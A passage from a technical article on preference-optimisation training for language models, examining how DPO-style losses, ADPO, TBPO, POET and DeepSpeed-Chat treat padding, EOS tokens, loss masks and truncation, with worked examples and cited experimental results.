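which is lowest when σ(a) equals $f$. If $f$ is one half, the pushes cancel and $a$ stays at zero. If $f$ is 0.3, as could happen where judges favour longer answers, $a$ settles at about −0.85. The trained model then makes EOS after EOS 0.43 times as probable as the reference model does.

A model that distinguishes the contexts can reduce the loss further by predicting EOS after a good response and another token after a bad one. It would in effect learn to grade finished responses, but the grade would appear only after the first EOS, where it cannot influence the text.

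### Pairs with a large length gap

The number of added tokens equals the difference in length between the two responses. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 400, with $k=1$, the loss has 400 terms, 300 of which compare an added EOS token with a real one. The starting loss is about 277, of which those 300 terms contribute 208. With two 100-token responses, the starting loss would be about 69, a quarter as much.

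Larger windows reduce the starting loss but hardly change the proportion of windows with only padding on the chosen side. With $k=8$, the pair has 50 windows and a starting loss of about 35. The 100 chosen tokens fill twelve windows and half of the thirteenth, so the other 37 windows (74%) have only padding on that side.

A high loss value doesn't by itself mean a large update. At the start of training, the gradient weight on each token is β/2 under both DPO and the token-level static loss. But only the 500 real tokens contribute to the gradient under DPO, while scored padding adds 300 EOS tokens, for a total of 800.

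The gap between the two methods widens during training. Suppose that each of the 400 positions reaches a margin of 0.05, with β at 1 and the added tokens still at zero. DPO adds these margins to get 20, and its weight falls to about two billionths, so the pair has practically no further effect. The token-level static loss still has a weight of 0.49 at every position. It therefore keeps changing the model on long pairs well after DPO would have practically stopped, even when only one response in the pair is long.

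TBPO sums the loss over positions. Averaging it instead would give every pair the same starting loss of 0.69, but three quarters of the loss in the example pair would still come from positions where one response has padding.

### Whether ADPO scores or masks its padding

It is unclear from what Oi and colleagues have published whether their experiments scored the added tokens. They specify the EOS padding and the division into windows, but not which log-ratios the added tokens receive. They wrote that they would release their code, but no public repository seems to be available.

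The indirect evidence is ambiguous about whether Oi and colleagues masked the padding. They built ADPO on TRL, the open-source library that contains Hugging Face's DPO program. In the forum post *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs*, a TRL user, jdebaer, quoted a line from version 0.16.0 that sets the log-probability of every token outside the loss mask to zero. If Oi and colleagues kept this line and let the library pad each batch, they masked the padding. But if they appended the EOS tokens to the responses before the library built its mask, the program would have scored those tokens as part of the response.

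The same five researchers described the method in a Japanese conference paper, 大井, 鵜飼 and colleagues' *自己回帰性を組み込んだ直接選好最適化* (2026). They point out that the static method compares real tokens near the end of the longer response with padding tokens, which may not be desirable. They think this explains why proportional division tends to score higher. The objection fits scored padding well, but it also applies to masked padding, where a real token is compared with a fixed zero.

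大井 and colleagues also write that the static method coincides with DPO when $k$ is large enough. Ordinary DPO leaves padding out of its sums, so this is exactly true only if the added tokens contribute zero. The remark is weak evidence that the added tokens were masked, since it concerns the formulas and not the code. The static family's scores therefore can't reliably show the effect of including padding in the sums.

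### The end of a response as an absorbing state

One advantage of padding is that it keeps tokens in the loss that TBPO would discard. In the example, these are the rejected tokens at positions 5 and 6, and the one at position 5 has the most negative log-ratio of all. Padding also adds little computing time. When Oi and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, the token-level static version took 2,301 seconds and DPO took 2,202.

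There is also a theoretical argument for padding with EOS. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise rewards, has long used a similar method for episodes of different lengths. When an episode ends, the agent enters an absorbing state, which it can never leave and which normally gives zero reward. Formally, every episode then goes on for ever, so one formula covers them all. A response padded with EOS has the same form because the model never resumes after it stops.

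*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the reward assigned in the absorbing state can bias learning. The paper studied adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns rewards for actions that look like the expert's. Many of these algorithms learn the rewards during an episode but implicitly assign zero to everything after it.

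One common reward formula produces only positive numbers. Ending the episode replaces these rewards with zeros, so the agent benefits from continuing, regardless of what the expert did. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which the expert reaches a goal in two steps. An agent that goes back once before finishing earns about 37% more reward than the expert, with rewards discounted by 1% per step. The bias can also hide a useless classifier, because any positive reward may be enough to produce good behaviour in tasks that reward survival.

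Another common formula produces only negative rewards, which encourages agents to end the episode early. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, a 2020 paper, calls these two effects survival bias and termination bias, and argues that rewards that can be positive or negative avoid both. However, Kostrikov and colleagues observed that one such reward is mostly negative early in training, because the classifier easily recognises an untrained agent, and that agents then often learn to finish early.

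One remedy is to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. The classifier receives an extra input that marks the state as absorbing, so it can learn whether the expert would have ended up there. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) notes, as a drawback, that this turns a finite task into an infinite one and requires changes to the environment.

In these terms, masked padding gives the absorbing state a reward of zero and scored padding gives it a learned reward. The analogy doesn't hold for the token-level static loss, so it isn't a reason to prefer scored padding there. An agent in reinforcement learning maximises the sum of all future rewards, so a reward in the absorbing state affects whether it ends the episode. In the token-level static loss, the added EOS at position 5 has its own term, and its log-ratio doesn't enter the term at position 4,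 where the model either stops or continues.

In a true absorbing state, only EOS could follow EOS, so both models would give it probability 1 and its log-ratio would be zero. ADPO's theory leads to the same value, because it subtracts an average from each token's reward, and that average equals the reward when the token has no alternatives. The absorbing-state argument therefore supports padding with a log-ratio of zero. Scored padding can have a nonzero log-ratio because the network can still give other tokens some probability after EOS.

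A zero also doesn't create the survival bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found with positive rewards. At any prefix, each model's next-token probabilities add up to one, so if the trained model makes some tokens more likely than the reference model does, it must make others less likely. The log-ratios therefore can't all be positive.

### EOS padding in diffusion language models

The clearest measurements of how training on padding affects a model come from diffusion language models, which generate text differently. They start with a fixed number of blank positions and fill them in any order, using the tokens on both sides of each blank. The user sets the number of positions in advance, so the model has to put something in those the answer doesn't need. During training, developers usually fill the unused positions with EOS and include them in the loss, so this is scored padding in a supervised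 setting.

*Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that giving such models more positions to fill can make their answers shorter. Asked for a short Python function, one model wrote it correctly when given 128 positions, but when given 1,024 it wrote "Sure," and filled the rest with EOS tokens.

To test the cause, they trained two base models, LLaDA and Dream, on 500,000 examples and varied only the padding. One version padded responses with repeated EOS tokens. Another ended each response with a single EOS and filled the remaining positions with a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens. They also tried a single padding token separate from EOS. The table shows LLaDA's accuracy in per cent with 1,024 positions on MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K and HumanEval (programming).

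| Padding | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated EOS | 0.9 | 40.2 | 20.7 |
| Repeated EOS, filled in 16 successive blocks | 25.7 | 76.5 | 41.5 |
| One separate padding token | 21.9 | 15.9 | 39.0 |
| Seven padding tokens in a cycle | 34.3 | 79.6 | 40.2 |

With repeated EOS, MATH answers averaged 1.4 tokens before the first EOS, compared with 286 for the cycle of seven. Dream scored 0% on MATH with repeated EOS and 34.3% with the cycle. The mathematics scores come from random samples, some perhaps little larger than 100 problems, but sampling error can't explain differences this large.

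Kim and colleagues trace the failure to the last positions, which contain padding in nearly all training examples. The model therefore gives EOS a probability close to 1 there before it has written anything. The usual decoding method first fills the positions where the model is most confident, so it starts by writing EOS at the end of the sequence. Each EOS then makes EOS more likely in earlier positions, even ten tokens back, and the padding spreads into the space needed for the answer.

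Using EOS both to end a response and to pad it causes only part of the problem. A separate padding token greatly improved results on MATH and HumanEval but worsened them on GSM8K, because the model becomes highly confident in any single token repeated over the unused positions. *VoidPadding* (2026) also uses one separate token, but bans the model from producing it during generation, which keeps it from filling the answer.

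Further training can largely undo the damage. One pass over the 500,000 examples with the cycle of seven took about six GPU hours and raised an existing instruction-tuned LLaDA model from 3.0% to 72.7% on GSM8K. The cycle may cause the opposite problem in Dream, which often seems to have failed to stop. Its MATH answers nearly filled the available space, averaging 942 tokens when it had 1,024 positions and 470 when it had 512.

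*ρ-EOS* (2026) argues that training on padding is also useful because it teaches a diffusion model roughly how much space an answer needs. A high probability of EOS in the unfilled positions indicates that the remaining space is unnecessary. Its method uses this probability to lengthen or shorten the space during generation, without further training.

Kim and colleagues consider padding harmless in autoregressive models, because these models learn to stop at EOS and their training loss excludes the padding. A preference loss that scores padding removes the second protection. In the diffusion experiments, the loss on padded positions fell to nearly zero within 5% of one pass through the data, even when the padding was a repeating cycle of seven tokens. If models learn padding as quickly in preference training, they could widen their margins early on at positions where only one response has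 real tokens, before learning much from those tokens.

Autoregressive models are unlikely to lose nearly as much accuracy. They generate from left to right, predicting each token only from earlier ones, so an added EOS can't spread backwards into the answer. The results with 16 blocks support this. Filling the blocks in order brings a diffusion model closer to left-to-right generation, and it removed most of the loss on GSM8K and HumanEval, though less of it on MATH.

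Scored padding could still affect an autoregressive model, because the same parameters predict both the first EOS and the added ones. The direction of any such effect is harder to predict than in the diffusion experiments. Supervised training on padding always raises the probability of EOS, whereas a preference loss that scores padding lowers the probability of EOS after EOS whenever the rejected response is shorter.

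## Masking positions that only one response has

Masking lets a training program pad the shorter response without training on the padding. This is sufficient for DPO, but in a prefix-wise loss the longer response still has a real token opposite each padding token, and "masking" can refer to two different ways of treating that real token.

### The attention mask and the loss mask

An attention mask blocks the network from using its internal states at padding positions when it computes the probabilities at other positions. A loss mask controls which tokens' scores enter the loss. The two masks differ on the prompt, which the attention mask keeps and the loss mask excludes, because the model needs the prompt as context but doesn't have to learn to generate it.

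| Tokens | Attention mask | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Response, including its EOS | 1 | 1 |
| Padding | 0 | 0 |

Each position in an autoregressive model can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Padding after the response therefore can't affect the real tokens, but padding before the prompt would affect all of them if the attention mask didn't block it. The network still produces probabilities at the padded positions, whatever the attention mask contains, so a loss mask is needed to exclude them from the loss.

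### Dropping and zero-filling

DPO code commonly applies the loss mask by setting masked scores to zero before summing. In the example pair, the two masked positions add zero to the sum, so the margin stays at 1.9 and the loss at 0.139. Adding more masked positions would not change either value.

A prefix-wise loss applies the log-sigmoid at each position before summing. Because the log-sigmoid of zero is not zero, setting a masked token's contribution to 0 does not remove its position from the loss. At position 5, the masked chosen token contributes 0 and the real rejected token contributes −0.4, so the term is −log σ(0.4), or 0.513. Position 6 adds 0.644. To remove these terms, the program has to apply the mask after the log-sigmoid.

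Let $b^w_i$ be 1 if the chosen response has a real token at position $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and define $b^l_i$ likewise for the rejected response. Zero-filling the shorter side gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log\sigma\bigl(\beta b^{w}_i\ell^{\,w}_i-\beta b^{l}_i\ell^{\,l}_i\bigr),$$

and dropping the one-sided positions gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{drop}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{T}b^{w}_i\,b^{l}_i\,\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\ell^{\,w}_i-\beta\ell^{\,l}_i\bigr).$$

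The table shows what each does to the example pair, with β at 1.

| Treatment | DPO | Token-level prefix-wise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-fill the shorter side | margin 1.9, loss 0.139 | six terms, loss 3.312 |
| Drop one-sided positions | margin 1.4, loss 0.220 | four terms, loss 2.154 |

Under DPO, zero-filling the positions that only one response has reproduces the ordinary loss, while dropping them changes it. Hugging Face's program normally counts every real token, but setting `ld_alpha` to 0 masks the tokens beyond the shared length, which lowers the example's margin to 1.4.

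In the prefix-wise loss, zero-filling gives the two extra rejected tokens the same starting gradient weights as scored padding. The gradient pushes down the probability of both tokens, but there are no chosen tokens at those positions to push up. At position 5, the Bradley–Terry model compares the rejected token with an imaginary token to which the trained and reference models assign equal probability, and the label marks the imaginary token as better.

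The downward push on a rejected token also fades slowly when the chosen response has no token at that position. With β at 1, the weight on the rejected token falls to 0.01 only when the token is about a hundred times less probable than under the reference model. With β at 0.1, its log-ratio would have to reach −46 for the weight to fall that far.

If the chosen response is longer, training raises the probabilities of its extra tokens, but the loss can fall less because log-ratios have an upper limit. With β at 1, the term for a one-sided chosen token can't fall below log(1 + $p$), where $p$ is the reference model's probability for the token. For a predictable token with $p$ at 0.9, the term starts at 0.693 and can't go below 0.642. The term for a one-sided rejected token can fall towards zero. Zero-filling therefore makes it easier to reduce the loss on long rejected responses than on long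 chosen ones.

Programs usually pad every response to the length of the longest one in the batch, so both responses in a pair can have padding at the same position. Zero-filling adds a constant term of log 2 to the loss for each such position. If the longest response in the batch has 100 tokens, the example pair gains 94 of these terms, which raise its loss by about 65 without producing any gradient. If the program averages over all 100 positions, it also shrinks the useful gradient by dividing by 100 instead of 6.

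Dropping has none of these effects, but it discards the end of the longer response, which is equivalent to truncating it inside the loss. The log-ratios at positions 1 to 4 depend only on the prompt and the tokens up to position 4, so removing positions 5 and 6 doesn't change them. Cutting the rejected response to four tokens before training would give the same four terms and the same gradients, and would save the computation for the last two tokens.

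TBPO drops one-sided positions and ADPO's static family keeps them, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to tell from their scores which treatment is better. The distinction matters when adapting existing code, because a developer who takes per-token scores from a DPO program and moves the log-sigmoid inside the sum gets zero-filling by default.

### When padding and EOS share a number

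A loss mask has to mark where padding begins. One shortcut is to search the padded sequence for the padding token's ID and mask every match. This works as long as no real token has that ID. However, many programs pad with EOS, in which case the shortcut also masks the EOS that ends the response.

In the example, the shortcut masks the EOS tokens at positions 4, 5 and 6 of the padded chosen row and the rejected response's EOS at position 6. The chosen sum falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the rejected sum rises from −1.1 to −1.0, so the DPO margin is 1.5 instead of 1.9. In a prefix-wise loss that drops one-sided positions, the chosen response appears to have only three tokens, so only three terms remain. The numbers look plausible in both cases, but no pair in the dataset directly trains the model on when to stop.

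Users of Hugging Face's libraries have run into this fault in supervised training. In the forum thread *GPT2 finetuned with eos token will never yield eos token during generation*, a user describes training DistilGPT2, a small language model, on texts with EOS inserted after some of them. The loss fell steadily, but the model always wrote until it reached the length limit. The user traced the problem to the library's standard collator, which assembles sequences into a batch. The collator always masks the padding token in the labels, the copy of each row that specifies which tokens the model should predict. The full title of another thread from 2024, *Mistral trouble when fine-tuning*, advises against giving padding the same number as EOS.

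The fault doesn't always have visible effects. In *PAD token set to EOS*, PereLluis13 pointed out that the alignment-handbook, a collection of training recipes, reuses EOS as padding and so excludes the tokens that end each turn from the loss. Yet the supervised model and the DPO model trained from it still seemed able to end their turns. PereLluis13 asked whether the developers had done something to correct for this.

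One possible explanation is that the models had already learned to stop in an earlier stage of training. Masking EOS removes the training signal for stopping but doesn't make stopping less likely. Preference training usually starts from a model that already ends its answers properly, so the fault could go unnoticed for longer than in a model still learning to stop.

DPO programs can avoid the ambiguity by marking padding with a value that isn't a token ID. EasyDeL, another open-source training library, has separate settings in its DPO program for the values that pad the inputs and the labels. The label padding value defaults to −100, which is not the ID of any token. A mask built from the −100s keeps the real EOS, provided that the program didn't place them by searching for the padding token's ID.

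Hugging Face's DPO program uses a collator written for preference pairs, not the language-modelling collator that caused the trouble with DistilGPT2. It also accepts a custom collator, which can reintroduce the fault. The safest method is to build the mask from each response's length before padding. For the example's chosen response, the program writes four ones and then adds two zeros when it pads, so it doesn't have to identify padding by token ID. Printing one padded batch and checking that the last real token has a 1 in the loss mask takes a minute and would have caught the error in every case above.

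### Leaving EOS out on purpose

Some developers might want to exclude EOS deliberately. Li, Lan and Qi (2025) suggest this in *InSPO* as an option for their method, which scores each response with the other response also in the model's context. Their code sets masked log-probabilities to zero before adding them. In variants that average over a response, it also divides by the number of unmasked tokens, because the zeros would otherwise pull the average towards zero.

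They recommend the exclusion for pairs with "different truncation patterns". Training programs cut responses that exceed a length limit, which removes the end-of-sequence token (EOS). One case in *test dpo trainer*, a copy of the automatic tests for Hugging Face's DPO program, limits responses to a single token, and the expected output has one ordinary token on each side and no EOS. If the limit cuts only one response in a pair, only the other response has a score for stopping.

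If the limit is five tokens, the rejected response in the example loses its EOS, and the margin falls from 1.9 to 1.8. Without the EOS scores, the margin is 1.5 whether or not the program cuts the response. Excluding EOS reduces variance in the sense that the margin no longer depends on whether EOS fits within the limit. The margin would still change if the limit also removed ordinary tokens.

Li and colleagues add that the exclusion can help when the lengths are very different, because the position of EOS is then a weaker sign of content quality. Whether it helps depends on why the judge preferred the chosen response. If the judge liked a four-token answer because it was brief, its EOS is the token that best reflects the preference.

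Excluding EOS has the same drawback as the accidental fault. The margin is 1.5, as it was with the shared number, and DPO no longer directly trains the model to stop after the third chosen token. Li and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the EOS exclusion, so the claimed reduction in variance is argued for but not measured. A narrower rule would exclude EOS only from pairs in which the length limit cut off one response, and would keep the EOS training signal in all other pairs.

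Raising the token limit may be a better remedy than either. In one of their experiments with Llama 3 8B, Li and colleagues varied the combined limit for the prompt and both responses, with the rejected response capped at 40% of the total. Raising the combined limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.8% to 40.5%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, from 32.8% to 35.9%. DPO would probably gain less from a higher limit, because their method puts both responses into one sequence and so needs more space than DPO does.

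### Position-by-position scores in DeepSpeed-Chat

Before ADPO, DeepSpeed-Chat already used a loss that compares responses position by position. Microsoft released this open-source program for reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2023, and it uses the loss to train a separate reward model. The usual reward-model loss, as given in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts one score per response into a single log-sigmoid. DeepSpeed-Chat instead scores every token and compares the scores at matching positions.

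*DeepSpeed-Chat RLHF 阶段代码解读(1)*, a Chinese guide to the program, reproduces the code. For each pair, the code does the following:

1. It finds the first padding token in each row, which marks the end of that response.
2. It finds the first position at which the two rows differ.
3. It sets the end of the range to the larger of the two response ends.
4. It applies the log-sigmoid to the score difference at every position in the range and averages the results.

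The range therefore ends where the longer response ends. Beyond the end of the shorter response, the loss compares a real token's score with the score at a padding position, which is a form of scored padding. A comment in the code describes the loss as covering only "the different tokens before padding", which is true of the longer response but not of the shorter one. The program passes an attention mask to the network, which still computes scores at the padded positions. Taking the smaller of the two ends in step 3 would drop the one-sided positions.

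Starting the loss at the first token where the two rows differ is harmless. Before that token, a left-to-right model gives both rows the same score at each position, so the margin is zero and the two gradients cancel. Those positions would only add a constant log 2 each to the loss.

The guide runs the code on one pair, whose prompt asks for the first line of a well-known Chinese poem. The chosen response gives the line, and the rejected one is just three characters long. The scoring layer is untrained, so the scores are arbitrary, but they show how much padding can affect the loss. At the last real token, the chosen response scores 0.004 and the rejected one 0.262. Comparing only these two scores would give a loss of about 0.83. The position-by-position loss is 0.40, the same as if the chosen response led by about 0.7 at every position. The rejected response is so short that padding probably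 fills its side of most of the compared positions, so the loss is low even though the rejected response has the higher final score.

Padding has a clearer meaning in DeepSpeed-Chat than in ADPO. DeepSpeed-Chat computes each score from the network's state after it has processed everything up to that position, so the score rates the whole prefix, whereas a token log-ratio belongs to one token. A score on padding can therefore be treated as another rating of the finished response, which is then compared with the part of the longer response written so far. But the code takes the final reward from the last real token, so the scores on padding are not used after training.

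The code also relies on the padding token's ID to find where each response ends. In the guide's example, each text ends with a special token that differs from the padding token, so the two aren't confused. Sequences for Meta's OPT models begin with the padding token, so the code has a setting that skips this first match. Without it, the code would place the end of every response at the first token. The model that zen-E published in *OPT-350m reward model by DeepSpeed-Chat* was trained with a class that includes this setting.

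### Masks chosen by content

Some recent methods mask or down-weight tokens based on the tokens themselves, rather than on whether the other response has a token at the same position. These methods address a different problem from unequal length, and in a prefix-wise loss they would make it harder to match the two responses.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) removes the most common tokens from the DPO score. Its method, Anisotropic DPO (ADPO), is unrelated to Autoregressive DPO. The method counts tokens in 4,000 training pairs and masks every vocabulary entry that makes up more than 0.2% of the response tokens. For Llama 3, this covers about 50 entries, including "the", "and", commas, full stops and line breaks. The mask applies to the loss, not to attention, so the model still reads these tokens as context.

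Saini and colleagues reason that common tokens occur on both sides of a pair and are little help in judging which response is better. Across three tokenisers, the masked entries made up 36% to 41% of the tokens in unseen responses and about half of the overlap between chosen and rejected responses. They then gave complete and edited responses to an existing reward model and compared its choices with human labels. Agreement was 67.8% for complete responses, 61.4% without the frequent tokens, and 51.7% with only the frequent tokens, which is barely better than guessing.

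On AlpacaEval 2, the mask raised the length-controlled win rate from 50.4% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B and from 49.7% to 52.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. On Arena-Hard, the gains were 1.6 and 1.3 points. The Llama 3 figures show that the result depends heavily on how many entries the mask covers.

| Masked entries | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 50.4 |
| About 25 most frequent | 48.2 |
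| About 50 most frequent | 53.1 |
| About 100 most frequent | 42.7 |
| 50 chosen at random | 50.2 |
| 50 of medium frequency | 49.7 |

Masking the 25 most frequent tokens lowered the score by more than two points, which suggests that these tokens are not just noise. Only one of the three thresholds beat DPO, so the best setting may not carry over to other models or datasets.

EOS may be part of the reason. It occurs once per complete response, so it makes up more than 0.2% of tokens when those responses average fewer than 500 tokens. In a separate analysis of the masks, Saini and colleagues list an end token among the masked entries for both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The end token ranks 45th of 50 for Llama 3, so a mask of 25 entries would have left it in the loss. They don't mention it in their summary of the tokens masked for training, so it is unclear whether the trained models lost their direct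 signal for stopping.

Masking by content doesn't make the two responses equally long. Suppose the second chosen token and the fifth rejected token in the example are commas. Masking them leaves three chosen tokens and five rejected ones. DPO can still sum each side, for a margin of 0.6 − (−0.7) = 1.3. A prefix-wise loss now has a one-sided position in the middle, at position 2, as well as one at the end.

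Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, use weights instead of an all-or-nothing mask, and apply them only to rejected tokens. Their aim is to spare the good parts of a rejected response, such as the correct steps of a calculation that goes wrong at the end. For each rejected token, they compute the gradient that would make it more likely and take its dot product with the gradient for the chosen response. They do the same with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset and keep the larger of the two results, $s_t$. A high value means that pushing the token down would also undo some of what the model should learn from chosen responses. The weight is

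$$w_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right),$$

where the maximum runs over the tokens of the same rejected response. The fraction always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights lie between about 0.27 and 0.73. Every rejected token therefore counts for less than under DPO, and a token whose gradient is unrelated to the chosen ones has a weight of 0.5.

Dutulescu and colleagues compute the weights once, before training, using a small set of added parameters, because computing separate gradients for every token over the full model would require too much computation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. Their method scored an average of 0.97 points higher than DPO and 0.65 points higher than the best competing method across 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, programming and question answering. When they lowered β, which allows the model to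 move further from the reference, DPO's results worsened sharply while their method's kept improving.

Part of the difference from DPO may come from the weaker penalty on rejected responses as a whole, rather than from the choice of tokens. If all six rejected tokens in the example had a weight of 0.5, the rejected sum would be −0.55 and the margin 1.35. The longer response would then influence the margin less, but the margin would still compare six rejected tokens with four chosen ones.

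## Truncating both responses to the shorter length

Dropping positions that only one response reaches from a loss has the same effect as cutting the longer response before training. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this cut a separate method, Prefix-Oriented Equal-length Training (POET). It shortens the longer response in every pair to the length of the shorter one, then runs an ordinary preference loss on the result. They tested it with losses that make one comparison per pair and would work without the cut, so the case for POET is that a model learns more from the shared length than from the complete responses.

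### One cut and an unchanged loss

In the example pair, POET keeps all four chosen tokens and the first four rejected ones. As with dropped positions, the DPO margin falls from 1.9 to 1.4 and the loss rises to 0.220. The gradient weight rises from 0.13 to 0.20 and applies to eight tokens instead of ten. Truncation also removes the rejected response's EOS.

POET has no settings to tune and works with any pairwise loss. Xiao and colleagues combined it with DPO and with SimPO, a loss that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and uses no reference model. After truncation, SimPO divides the summed log-probabilities of both responses by the same length.

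POET compares each pair of responses once, at the shorter length, and not at every prefix as its name might suggest. Xiao and colleagues argue that because the shorter length varies from pair to pair, the dataset as a whole trains the model on prefixes of many lengths. A loss with a term for every position could use the same truncated pairs, and TBPO in effect does so by stopping at the end of the shorter response.

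The motivation for truncation is that a model is most uncertain about its first tokens, when it has the least context. Early mistakes also carry forward, because the model conditions each later token on them. DPO nevertheless gives every token in a response the same weight, so hundreds of later tokens can outweigh a few consequential early ones. Xiao and colleagues regard this equal weighting as one cause of what they call the reward-generation gap, in which a model's training scores improve without a matching improvement in its answers.

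POET addresses this only indirectly. It shifts training towards the opening only in pairs with unequal lengths, and it doesn't increase the weight of early tokens relative to the later ones it keeps. Suppose the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. DPO pushes the probabilities of 400 tokens up and 100 down, while POET pushes 100 up and 100 down. If both responses have 400 tokens, POET changes nothing, and the first ten tokens still make up 2.5% of each response.

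### What the equal-length theorem proves

Xiao and colleagues support POET with a theorem, according to which comparing prefixes of equal length leads to the same optimal model as comparing whole responses. Write $n$ for the shared length, $R_n$ for the sum of the first $n$ token rewards and $V_n$ for the value after $n$ tokens. The theorem assumes that the chosen prefix wins with probability

$$P_n=\sigma\bigl((R^w_n+V^w_n)-(R^l_n+V^l_n)\bigr).$$

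The score of a prefix thus includes both what it has already earned and what it can still earn.

The proof uses the identity that Rafailov and colleagues derived for the optimal model, $r_i=\beta\ell_i+V_{i-1}-V_i$. Adding it up over the first $n$ tokens cancels all the values except the first and the last:

$$R_n+V_n=V_0+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i.$$

As before, $V_0$ cancels in the comparison, which leaves

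$$P_n=\sigma\!\left(\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell^{\,w}_i-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell^{\,l}_i\right).$$

This is DPO's formula applied to the truncated responses, so if the labels followed $P_n$, the model that is optimal for whole responses would also be optimal for the truncated ones.

The theorem allows the two responses to be cut at different positions, so it can't explain why equal lengths should work better than unequal ones. In the example, keeping two chosen tokens and five rejected ones gives a margin of 0.6 − (−1.0) = 1.6, and the identity still holds on each side. If one keeps every token, both final values are zero and the formula is ordinary DPO.

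The assumption about the labels is harder to satisfy. $P_n$ describes a judge who compares prefixes and considers how well each is likely to continue, but a preference dataset records comparisons of complete responses. If the log-ratios in the example belong to the optimal model, a judge of the complete responses would prefer the chosen one with probability σ(1.9), or 0.87, and a judge of the four-token prefixes would do so with probability σ(1.4), or 0.80. The probabilities differ because the reward from the rejected response's last two tokens was 0.5 less than the value of the prefix before them. POET uses labels for the complete responses but leaves out those two tokens, so it pushes the four-token margin towards 1.9, although the optimal margin is 1.4.

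Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute the values, but argue that the difference $V^w_n-V^l_n$ becomes negligible when $n$ is large, because the gap in quality between the two prefixes eventually stops growing. But even if the gap has stopped growing, the two values need not be equal at POET's cut. The shorter response has ended and has a remaining value of zero, while the longer one is unfinished and may still have much to gain or lose. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model's whole score arrives with EOS, so the finished response's score is entirely in $R_n$, while the unfinished one's is still almost entirely in $V_n$.

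The division between $R_n$ and $V_n$ is also partly arbitrary. Rafailov and colleagues treat two token rewards as equivalent if they differ only by a potential, a number assigned to each state that is added to the reward on entering the state and subtracted on leaving it. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal model but can have very different values halfway through a response. Only the sum $R_n+V_n$ stays the same, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt and cancels when the two responses are compared. So whether a cut is safe depends on whether this sum ranks the truncated responses in the same order as the label. An experiment can check that without separating the two terms.

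### How early quality differences appear

Xiao and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs on general instructions. They cut both responses at a range of positions and had a language model complete each prefix several times. A reward model, ArmoRM, scored the completed answers, and they used the average score to measure the quality of the prefix. The completions came from Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral 7B, and from a version of Llama 3 8B with supervised training only. With both models, prefixes of the chosen responses scored higher than those of the rejected ones even when the prefixes were short. The gap grew with prefix length, but more and more slowly, until it was almost constant.

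This curve is an average, so it can hide pairs in which the order reverses. In a separate test, Xiao and colleagues truncated the longer response to the length of the shorter one, as POET does, then completed it and compared the result with the shorter response, which was already complete. The original order held in 91.4% of cases on UltraFeedback, with Zephyr writing the completions, and in 93.8% and 98.5% of cases on v0.1 and v0.2, two datasets of responses written by Llama 3 8B Instruct.

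This test comes close to the condition in the theorem, since completing a prefix is a way to estimate its prospects. However, the 98.5% is probably too high, because ArmoRM both chose the winners in v0.2 and checked them. A weaker reward model labelled v0.1, so the two reward models may already have disagreed on some of the reversed pairs before the cut. The UltraFeedback figure is probably too low, because other models wrote those responses and Zephyr's completions may differ a good deal from the text they replace.

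In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern. They cut every response to a fixed share of its own length, then trained reward models based on a small Gemma model on the shortened data. The table shows the models' accuracy in per cent on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Training data | Full | 50% | 40% | 33% | 25% |
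|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |
| SHP | 70.1 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 68.8 | 67.1 |

Discarding half of every response never reduced performance by as much as a point on any of the four datasets, and it improved performance considerably on RLHFlow. Keeping a quarter reduced performance by between 3 and 10 points. People wrote the responses in SHP, so the signal early in the responses isn't just a side effect of machine-written text.

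The total accuracy was unchanged partly because a gain in one category cancelled a loss in another. When only half of each Skywork response was kept, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 73.2%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 77.7%. The rise is surprising, since one would expect missing endings to hurt reasoning most. Qi and colleagues offer no theory of which parts of a response contain the preference signal.

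### Results with DPO and SimPO

Xiao and colleagues trained four models. The two base models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had only supervised training beforehand and were trained on UltraFeedback. The other two, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B Instruct, were finished chat models and were trained on new responses they had generated to UltraFeedback's prompts. POET reused, unchanged, the DPO and SimPO settings that earlier work had tuned for complete responses, which if anything favours the baselines.

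The table gives the length-controlled (LC) and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, the average answer length in characters on that benchmark, and the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Model | Method | LC (%) | Raw (%) | Length | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
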